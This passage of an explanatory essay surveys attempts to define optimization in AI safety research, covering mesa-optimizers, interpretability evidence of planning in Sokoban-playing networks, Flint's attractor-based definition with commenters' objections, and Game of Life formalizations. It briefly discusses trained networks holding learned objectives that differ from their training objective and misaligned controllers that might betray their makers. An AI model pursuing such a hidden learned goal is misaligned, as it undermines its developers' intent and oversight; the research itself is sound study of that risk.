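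Demski did not claim that his distinction was the only correct one. He also considered whether selection and control are two ways of analyzing a system rather than two kinds of system. We can treat a chess program as a controller when we ask whether it beats its opponent, and as a selection process when we ask how well it searches its tree of moves. He thought that the two might also be dangerous in different ways. A powerful controller without any search might be severely misaligned, but it would not explicitly plan to betray its makers.

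### Looking for search in trained networks

Filan wanted a definition that an engineer could check before running a program. In the 2021 interview, Hubinger said he had no idea how often trained networks were mesa-optimizers, because researchers couldn't look inside them well enough to know whether they were searching. He guessed that most were not. He thought OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2 at a roughly professional level, was probably more like a "grab bag of heuristics" that training had selected for winning.

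Researchers have since found strong evidence of planning in a few small networks, especially ones that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a grid and onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level impossible to solve. These networks are *model-free*, meaning their designers didn't build in any model of how the game works or any procedure for planning.

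Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, counted an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. They trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, on the network's internal activity. The probes could predict, for each square on the board, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. Together, these predictions often formed a connected route from a box to a target.

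A probe might pick up information that the network never uses, so the researchers also tried changing the plans. They made 200 levels where the agent could walk a short or long route, and 200 where it could push a box along a short or long route. The agent normally takes the short route. The researchers altered its internal activity to represent the long route instead, and counted how often it solved the level that way. When they altered the final layer, this worked 98.8% of the time for walking and 80.6% for pushing. Similar changes based on random probes worked 27.8% and 4.1% of the time, although the walking figure varied enormously between random probes.

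These results show that the plans affect what the agent does. Whether the agent *evaluates* its plans matters most for the definition by internal search, but the evidence that it does is weaker. That evidence consists mainly of examples where the agent seems to start on a tempting route, find it blocked, and switch to another.

A second team went further by examining how the plans are made. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found a plan inside such a network that predicted its actions about 50 steps ahead. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) partly worked out the planning algorithm from the network's weights. The network stores its plan in "path channels", each of which mostly represents movement in one direction. It extends paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from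 the targets. When a path hits an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and erases it. When two paths compete, the stronger one suppresses the other.

To test whether these channels hold the plan, the researchers erased what the network had stored in them from earlier steps. Doing this to all 59 path channels reduced the share of levels it solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still caused a drop of 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference. The researchers found the same main mechanisms in four other networks they trained separately.

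Taufeeque and colleagues concluded that mesa-optimizers that act as agents exist, and that this network is one. They identified the strength of the signals in the path channels as something like a learned objective. This differs from the training objective, which subtracted 0.1 points for every step. The network usually takes the shorter of two routes because the shorter one connects to its target sooner and then suppresses the other, not because the signals measure path length. The researchers used this to make the network take the longer route.

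This is a real example of Filan's puzzle about the argmin program. The network behaves as if it prefers short routes, but that preference comes from the timing of its search and isn't in anything that looks like its objective. We could say that its mesa-objective ignores length and its search is biased, or that the timing is part of how it represents the objective. Either way, it's hard to deny that something in the network is comparing possible plans.

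Finding a search inside a network doesn't prove that the search determines what the network does. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes a chess-playing network that looks ahead, but whose learned habits can override the result. It also cites work showing that networks can do arithmetic with a collection of heuristics rather than a general algorithm. The Sokoban networks are tiny compared with the models behind modern AI agents, and Taufeeque's team considered it an open question whether those larger models internally optimize a goal.

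### Filan's review of his own post

Filan reviewed his post for *The LessWrong 2018 Review*, the users' retrospective on that year's writing. He still endorsed it and said that its view of agency as a mechanical fact about how a system works shaped how he did his research. He thought its main contribution was to ask for a definition of optimization that avoids his counterexamples and, ideally, can be applied without running the system. As far as he knew, nobody had developed one.

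He wrote this after *Risks from Learned Optimization* had come out, so he presumably didn't think its definition fully met his demand. He also felt that his post had not "kicked off a fruitful public conversation", and that its value, if any, was in changing how other people thought about optimization.

The review almost certainly predates Flint's essay. Reviewing began in December 2019. The voting results in *2018 Review*, which were out by 24 January 2020, included thanks to Filan as one of the writers of the most upvoted reviews. Flint published his alternative, which defines optimization without requiring internal search, in June 2020.

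## Is optimization a tendency to reach a target despite disturbances?

Flint began *The ground of optimization* with a short program that computes the square root of two. It starts with an estimate, *x* = 1, and repeatedly nudges it to lower (*x*² − 2)², which is zero when *x* = √2, so the estimate settles there. Flint pointed out that you can overwrite the estimate with a different number while the program is running, and it will still end up at √2. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer if you did this to a variable they were using.

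He based his definition on this property. An *optimizing system* tends to move towards a small set of configurations, called the *target configuration set*, from anywhere in a larger set, called the *basin of attraction*. It keeps moving towards the same targets even when something disturbs it. A configuration is a physical arrangement of the whole system, which in this example includes the computer.

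Basins are easy to misjudge. This one is smaller than Flint thought. He took it to include every number the computer could store as the estimate, but with his step size, a program that starts from −1 heads for −√2 instead of √2, and one that starts from 100 overshoots by more each time and never settles.

### A ball, a robot and a tree

A ball placed anywhere in a valley rolls to the bottom, and if you push it partway up the slope, it rolls back down. The ball and the valley therefore form an optimizing system. The system has limits, since a ball pushed over the rim ends up somewhere else, and a cube wouldn't roll at all.

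Flint then added a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. The target is the same, but if somebody builds a barrier across the slope, the robot can lift the ball over it. Flint considered this a stronger optimizing system because it copes with more kinds of disturbance. He thought the two valleys differ only in degree, by how many kinds of disturbance each system can withstand and how large those disturbances can be.

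The robot also makes the system more fragile in some ways. Changing one bit of its memory might disable it or reverse its goal, so that it carries the ball to the highest point. Flint called a system *retargetable* if a microscopic change can give it a new target. One commenter thought this fragility was a problem for the definition, because a disturbance as small as flicking a switch can turn off a powerful AI and end a great deal of optimization. The commenter argued that we can't measure disturbances sensibly unless we already know which part of the system is doing the optimizing.

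Flint didn't think such a part always exists. He imagined a sealed space, 100 meters on each side, containing soil, air and one tree. Whether it starts as a seed or a sapling, the tree grows towards its full size. It keeps growing if you cut off a branch, and can sprout again if you cut through the trunk. Natural selection explains how trees came to exist, but it doesn't make this one grow. The tree's DNA can't do anything without the cells around it. Flint concluded that we should ask whether the whole system is an optimizing system, without expecting to find an optimizer inside it.

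### A cap that lets water in

Flint's definition correctly excludes the ten-parcel bottle from the optimizing systems, although the bottle scored 10 bits on Yudkowsky's measure. With an ordinary cap, all ten parcels end up inside only if they start there, and a parcel put on the table stays on the table. The target and the basin are therefore the same single arrangement.

A researcher at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, whose comments a colleague posted under the essay, objected that this answer relied on how Flint had chosen the basin. She imagined a bottle in a sealed room, with a cap that lets water in but not out. Any parcels outside the bottle bounce around the room until they hit the cap and go through. All 1,024 arrangements eventually lead to the one with every parcel inside, so the bottle is an optimizing system. But if we set the basin equal to the target,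 as Flint had done for the ordinary cap, the same bottle is not an optimizing system.

She suggested always starting with a basin larger than the target, and using the system's behavior to decide whether it qualifies. This works for both bottles. We can go further: once we have chosen a target, we can define the basin as every arrangement that leads to it. The basin then contains 1 arrangement for the ordinary cap and 1,024 for the one-way cap.

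No passive cap could do this to water vapor without breaking the second law of thermodynamics, but a lobster trap does something similar with lobsters. The trap, the lobsters and the seabed plausibly form an optimizing system whose target is to have all the lobsters in the trap. Flint would probably accept this, since he told another commenter that a container built to evaporate water and condense it in the middle would qualify, and compared that container to a ball rolling downhill. But for Filan, the trap looks like another bottle cap, a rigid object whose designer wanted something to stay inside.

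The definition also doesn't specify which target to consider. If you shake an ordinary capped bottle, the water settles at the bottom again, so the bottle is an optimizing system for the target of having water at the bottom. We missed this earlier because we only recorded whether each parcel was inside or outside. Another commenter noted that even the cap "optimizes" for keeping its shape, since it springs back when you bend it slightly.

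A third commenter argued that whether a system counts as optimizing depends mostly on whether the set of targets feels natural to the observer. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues more broadly that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because any such measure only indicates how well a formal model fits a system. That seems too strong as a criticism of Flint, because whether the water returns to the bottle doesn't depend on the observer, even though the observer chooses which target to ask about.

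### What the liver optimizes

Flint applied the same approach to Filan's liver example. A person trying to make money, together with the surrounding economy, is an optimizing system, because the person can overcome many obstacles to earning it. The liver is necessary for this, but Flint thought it was a mistake to ask whether the liver is the part that optimizes. He compared this to asking whether a planet or its star is the "engine of orbiting". He advised readers to "dissolve the concept of an optimizer" and ask about the overall system.

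Filan replied in the comments that he thought a liver is pretty clearly an optimizer, since it performs various tasks fairly reliably and helps keep the body stable. He had claimed only that it doesn't optimize his income. Calling a liver an optimizer conflicts with the definition by internal search, because a liver doesn't compare options.

Flint's test can help with the question Filan was asking. If the level of a toxin in Filan's blood rises, his liver clears it. If a thief empties his bank account, Filan may work overtime, but his liver works as before. It responds to disturbances in his blood but not in his finances. To use the test this way, though, we have to single out one part of the system, which Flint advised against.

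One commenter proposed doing this by saying that an object *solves a task* if adding it to an environment produces an optimizing system for the task's target. Flint liked the idea, but it brings back the original problem, because adding a liver to a man who lacks one produces a system that makes money. The commenter noticed a similar problem with accounting software, which produces correct accounts only when a person uses it. They suggested requiring the system to withstand changes in the person's behavior. That would exclude the liver too, since a liver can't make a man earn money once he stops trying.

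Filan thought the definition also handled his Go player correctly, though in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* he added that this might be true only against a weaker opponent.

### Metal bars and black holes

If you heat one end of a metal bar, the heat spreads until the whole bar is the same temperature. A commenter pointed out that this seems to make the bar an optimizing system, because it can start with any of a huge number of temperature patterns and ends up with one. It is also very robust, since removing a small piece of metal won't stop the heat from spreading, while removing a small piece of a computer could disable an AI running on it. The commenter worried that a trained program might "optimize" various incidental quantities, such as the average size of its network weights, and that we couldn't tell which ones mattered.

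Flint's discussion of the universe suggests a possible answer. The universe tends towards maximum disorder, but he said it is at most an extremely weak optimizing system, because nearly all possible arrangements of matter are already close to that state, making the target almost as large as the basin.

The bar looks like an optimizing system if we count temperature patterns, but hardly at all if we count arrangements of heat among individual atoms. Suppose each half of a bar has ten atoms, each atom can hold either one unit of heat or none, and there are ten units in total. There are 11 ways to divide the heat between the halves, and 3 of them are nearly even (4 and 6, 5 and 5, or 6 and 4). But if we count arrangements among individual atoms, 151,704 of the 184,756 are nearly even, or 82%. For a real bar, which has vastly more atoms, the figure would be very close to 100%.

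Counting atoms could also exclude examples Flint wanted to include. Another commenter considered a mushroom growing in a sealed container of dirt and air. Entropy increases as it grows, so there are more ways to arrange the atoms at the end than at the beginning. Counting microscopic arrangements therefore excludes the mushroom along with the bar, while counting the larger-scale features we care about includes both.

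Ramana Kumar, an AI safety researcher, gave the example of a large black hole in the middle of a galaxy, which pulls in matter and grows. When a commenter asked about this case, Flint agreed that it meets his definition of optimization and said that a large planet that absorbs smaller ones does too. He compared both to a ball rolling downhill and acknowledged that his definition was not yet a good account of agency.

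According to *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026), Heylighen (2023) also explained goal-directedness in terms of attractors, but limited it to systems far from thermodynamic equilibrium so that a ball in a bowl wouldn't count. The 2026 paper questions this restriction because it also excludes the lifelike patterns in Lenia, a simulated world with no obvious equivalent of energy. It suggests placing balls, Lenia patterns and living things on one spectrum, based on how complex their attractors are.

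### Adding dimensions, removing the target

Flint suggested measuring the degree of optimization by comparing the size of the target with that of the basin. One commenter pointed out that adding dummy dimensions can inflate this measure. Suppose we add ten switches, each of which turns itself off after one step, to the description of the one-way bottle. The basin grows from 1,024 arrangements to 1,048,576, but the target is still a single arrangement, so a measure in bits would rise from 10 to 20.

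Flint could reply that a configuration has to be physical, so we can't invent switches that don't exist. That reply wouldn't work for the commenter's other example, a program that repeatedly sets a variable to zero. Giving the variable 64 bits instead of 8 makes the basin enormously larger without making the task any harder. The commenter suggested choosing the simplest description of the system, but expected different observers to disagree about which was simplest.

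Another difficulty is that some goals have no final state. Someone who wants to travel as fast as possible will try to go faster whatever their speed, and Flint had noticed that a bank balance has no upper limit either. Several commenters suggested replacing the target set with a utility function that the system tends to increase. Flint worried that every system would then count as an optimizer, since we can always invent a ranking of configurations that matches its behavior. He wanted to keep the idea that the system can "get back on track" when pushed.

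The commenter replied with the example of a rock in a box in an otherwise empty universe. If you move the rock out of the box, nothing happens in response, and it is hard to see what ranking of configurations the system is moving up, unless every configuration ranks equally. Flint became more open to using a ranking, provided that someone could find a measure of how tightly the ranking constrains the system. That measure would need to be zero when every configuration ranks equally.

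### Solving a problem in one step

The previous examples suggest that Flint's definition includes too much, but it may also include too little. One commenter described a program that minimizes a function by solving for the answer directly, like the earlier one that found *x* = 3. The program doesn't start with a poor answer and gradually improve it, so it has no path from a basin to a target. If you overwrite one of its intermediate results, the final answer will probably be wrong.

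Flint found the case fascinating but asked why a definition involving time was a problem. The commenter replied that an optimization problem is defined only as finding the best value of something, with no mention of time, so it would be surprising if solving one had to involve time.

Direct solutions often contain gradual calculations. For example, the quadratic formula includes a square root, which a computer may find by repeated approximation. But the commenter noted that these calculations solve smaller problems, and the program's overall objective may be quite different. An AI might use gradual optimization for parts of a task and then combine the results in one step. Making the parts safe wouldn't necessarily make the whole safe.

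The omission matters less for a controller like Filan's, which acts repeatedly. Even if it calculates each action with a single formula, it can observe the effects of a disturbance and adjust its next action. The controller and its surroundings can then form an optimizing system, even though each calculation on its own does not.

### Is this just an attractor?

In the study of dynamical systems, an *attractor* is a set of states that a system tends to approach from many starting points, which make up its basin. Flint said that his concept was very close to this. A later reviewer of the essay argued that it was the same thing, and that the definition's mention of disturbances was redundant. If a disturbance leaves the system inside its basin, the system will by definition still move towards the target.

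The reviewer's larger complaint was that the definition leaves out learning, an objection the reviewer summed up as "agency = optimization + learning". Unlike a ball, which reaches the bottom of one particular valley, an agent can achieve its goal in many different worlds without knowing in advance which one it is in. The reviewer argued that without this distinction, a theory of dangerous optimization would group AI with pandemics and runaway global warming, which call for very different solutions.

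This is a convincing reason not to treat every optimizing system as an AI risk. It is a weaker objection to Flint's account of optimization, since he said that only some optimizing systems are agents. However, his only example of one that isn't an agent was a tree, not an AI system, and the reviewer doubted that there was an important class of AI systems that optimize without being agents.

### Checking without running

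Flint's definition has one clear advantage for Filan's engineer, which is that it gives the same answer however well somebody understands the code, unlike Yudkowsky's rule about better descriptions.

In principle, the engineer might not need to run the program either, because we can learn something about the basin from the code. In the square-root program, each step changes the estimate from *x* to *x* − 0.004*x*(*x*² − 2). From this formula, we can work out that any estimate further from zero than about 22.4 will move even further from zero at the next step.

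A trained controller is much harder to analyze. Its code may contain billions of numbers, and analyzing the code isn't enough, because the optimizing system also includes the controller's surroundings. The same controller might reliably steer one building towards 20 °C and fail in another. An engineer would probably test the system by running it from various starting states, disturbing it, and seeing whether it recovered. Testing in a simulation would be safer but would only cover the disturbances that somebody included.

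*Defining optimization*, from the wiki of the research group Dovetail, separates these two problems. A formal definition could determine whether a system is optimizing without providing a practical way to find out, so the group is also looking for effective methods of checking, possibly based on approximations. Flint's essay offers a definition but no general method, so it doesn't meet Filan's demand.

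### Optimization in the Game of Life

Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar tried to make Flint's ideas more precise in *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* (2021). They used Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbors are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. Everything in this world is a pattern of cells, including any agent and its environment.

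They called a pattern *p* robust for a property *P* within a set of contexts *C* if:

for every context *c* in *C*, placing *p* in *c* eventually leads to a board with property *P*

The contexts are different surroundings for the pattern, so they serve as disturbances. The basin of attraction is the largest set of contexts for which this works.

For example, a *glider* is a small pattern that moves diagonally across the board, and an *eater* is a pattern that can absorb it. Let *p* be an eater, let *C* be the boards where gliders approach it along a suitable path, and let *P* be a board with the eater alone on it. When a glider arrives, the eater absorbs it and returns to its original shape, so the eater is robust for *P* within *C*. Krakovna and Kumar compared it to the ball in the valley.

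Their equivalent of the bottle cap was a *block*, a square of four live cells that stays as it is. They said it wasn't an optimizing system, because it does nothing more specific than continue to exist and is easy to disrupt. But a commenter noted that a block can survive losing any one of its cells. The empty corner has exactly three live neighbors, so it comes alive again at the next step. A single live cell placed next to the block can still ruin it. The block's ability to repair itself doesn't count under the formal definition, which varies only the surroundings.

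The paper has the same difficulty over size as Flint. A pattern is more like an optimizing system if *C* is large and *P* is small, but the paper gives no clearly correct way to measure the size of either. It originally counted the empty board as an optimizing system, since a few stray live cells on it will die out. The example was withdrawn because any finite pattern would count for the same reason, as long as the stray cells were far enough away.

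They also suspected that robustness might conflict with retargetability. If a pattern works like a computer and reads its goal from a strip of cells, changing the strip gives it a new goal. But anything in the surroundings that alters the strip can also divert the pattern from its original goal.

Dovetail's researchers accept that attractors count as optimizers, even though simple ones are boring. They think the more interesting optimizers are agents. The bottle cap is harder for them, because a small addition greatly reduces the number of places the water can go. They wouldn't call a capped bottle sitting still an optimizing system, so a definition based on how much a system's possible futures narrow would need a reason to exclude this case.
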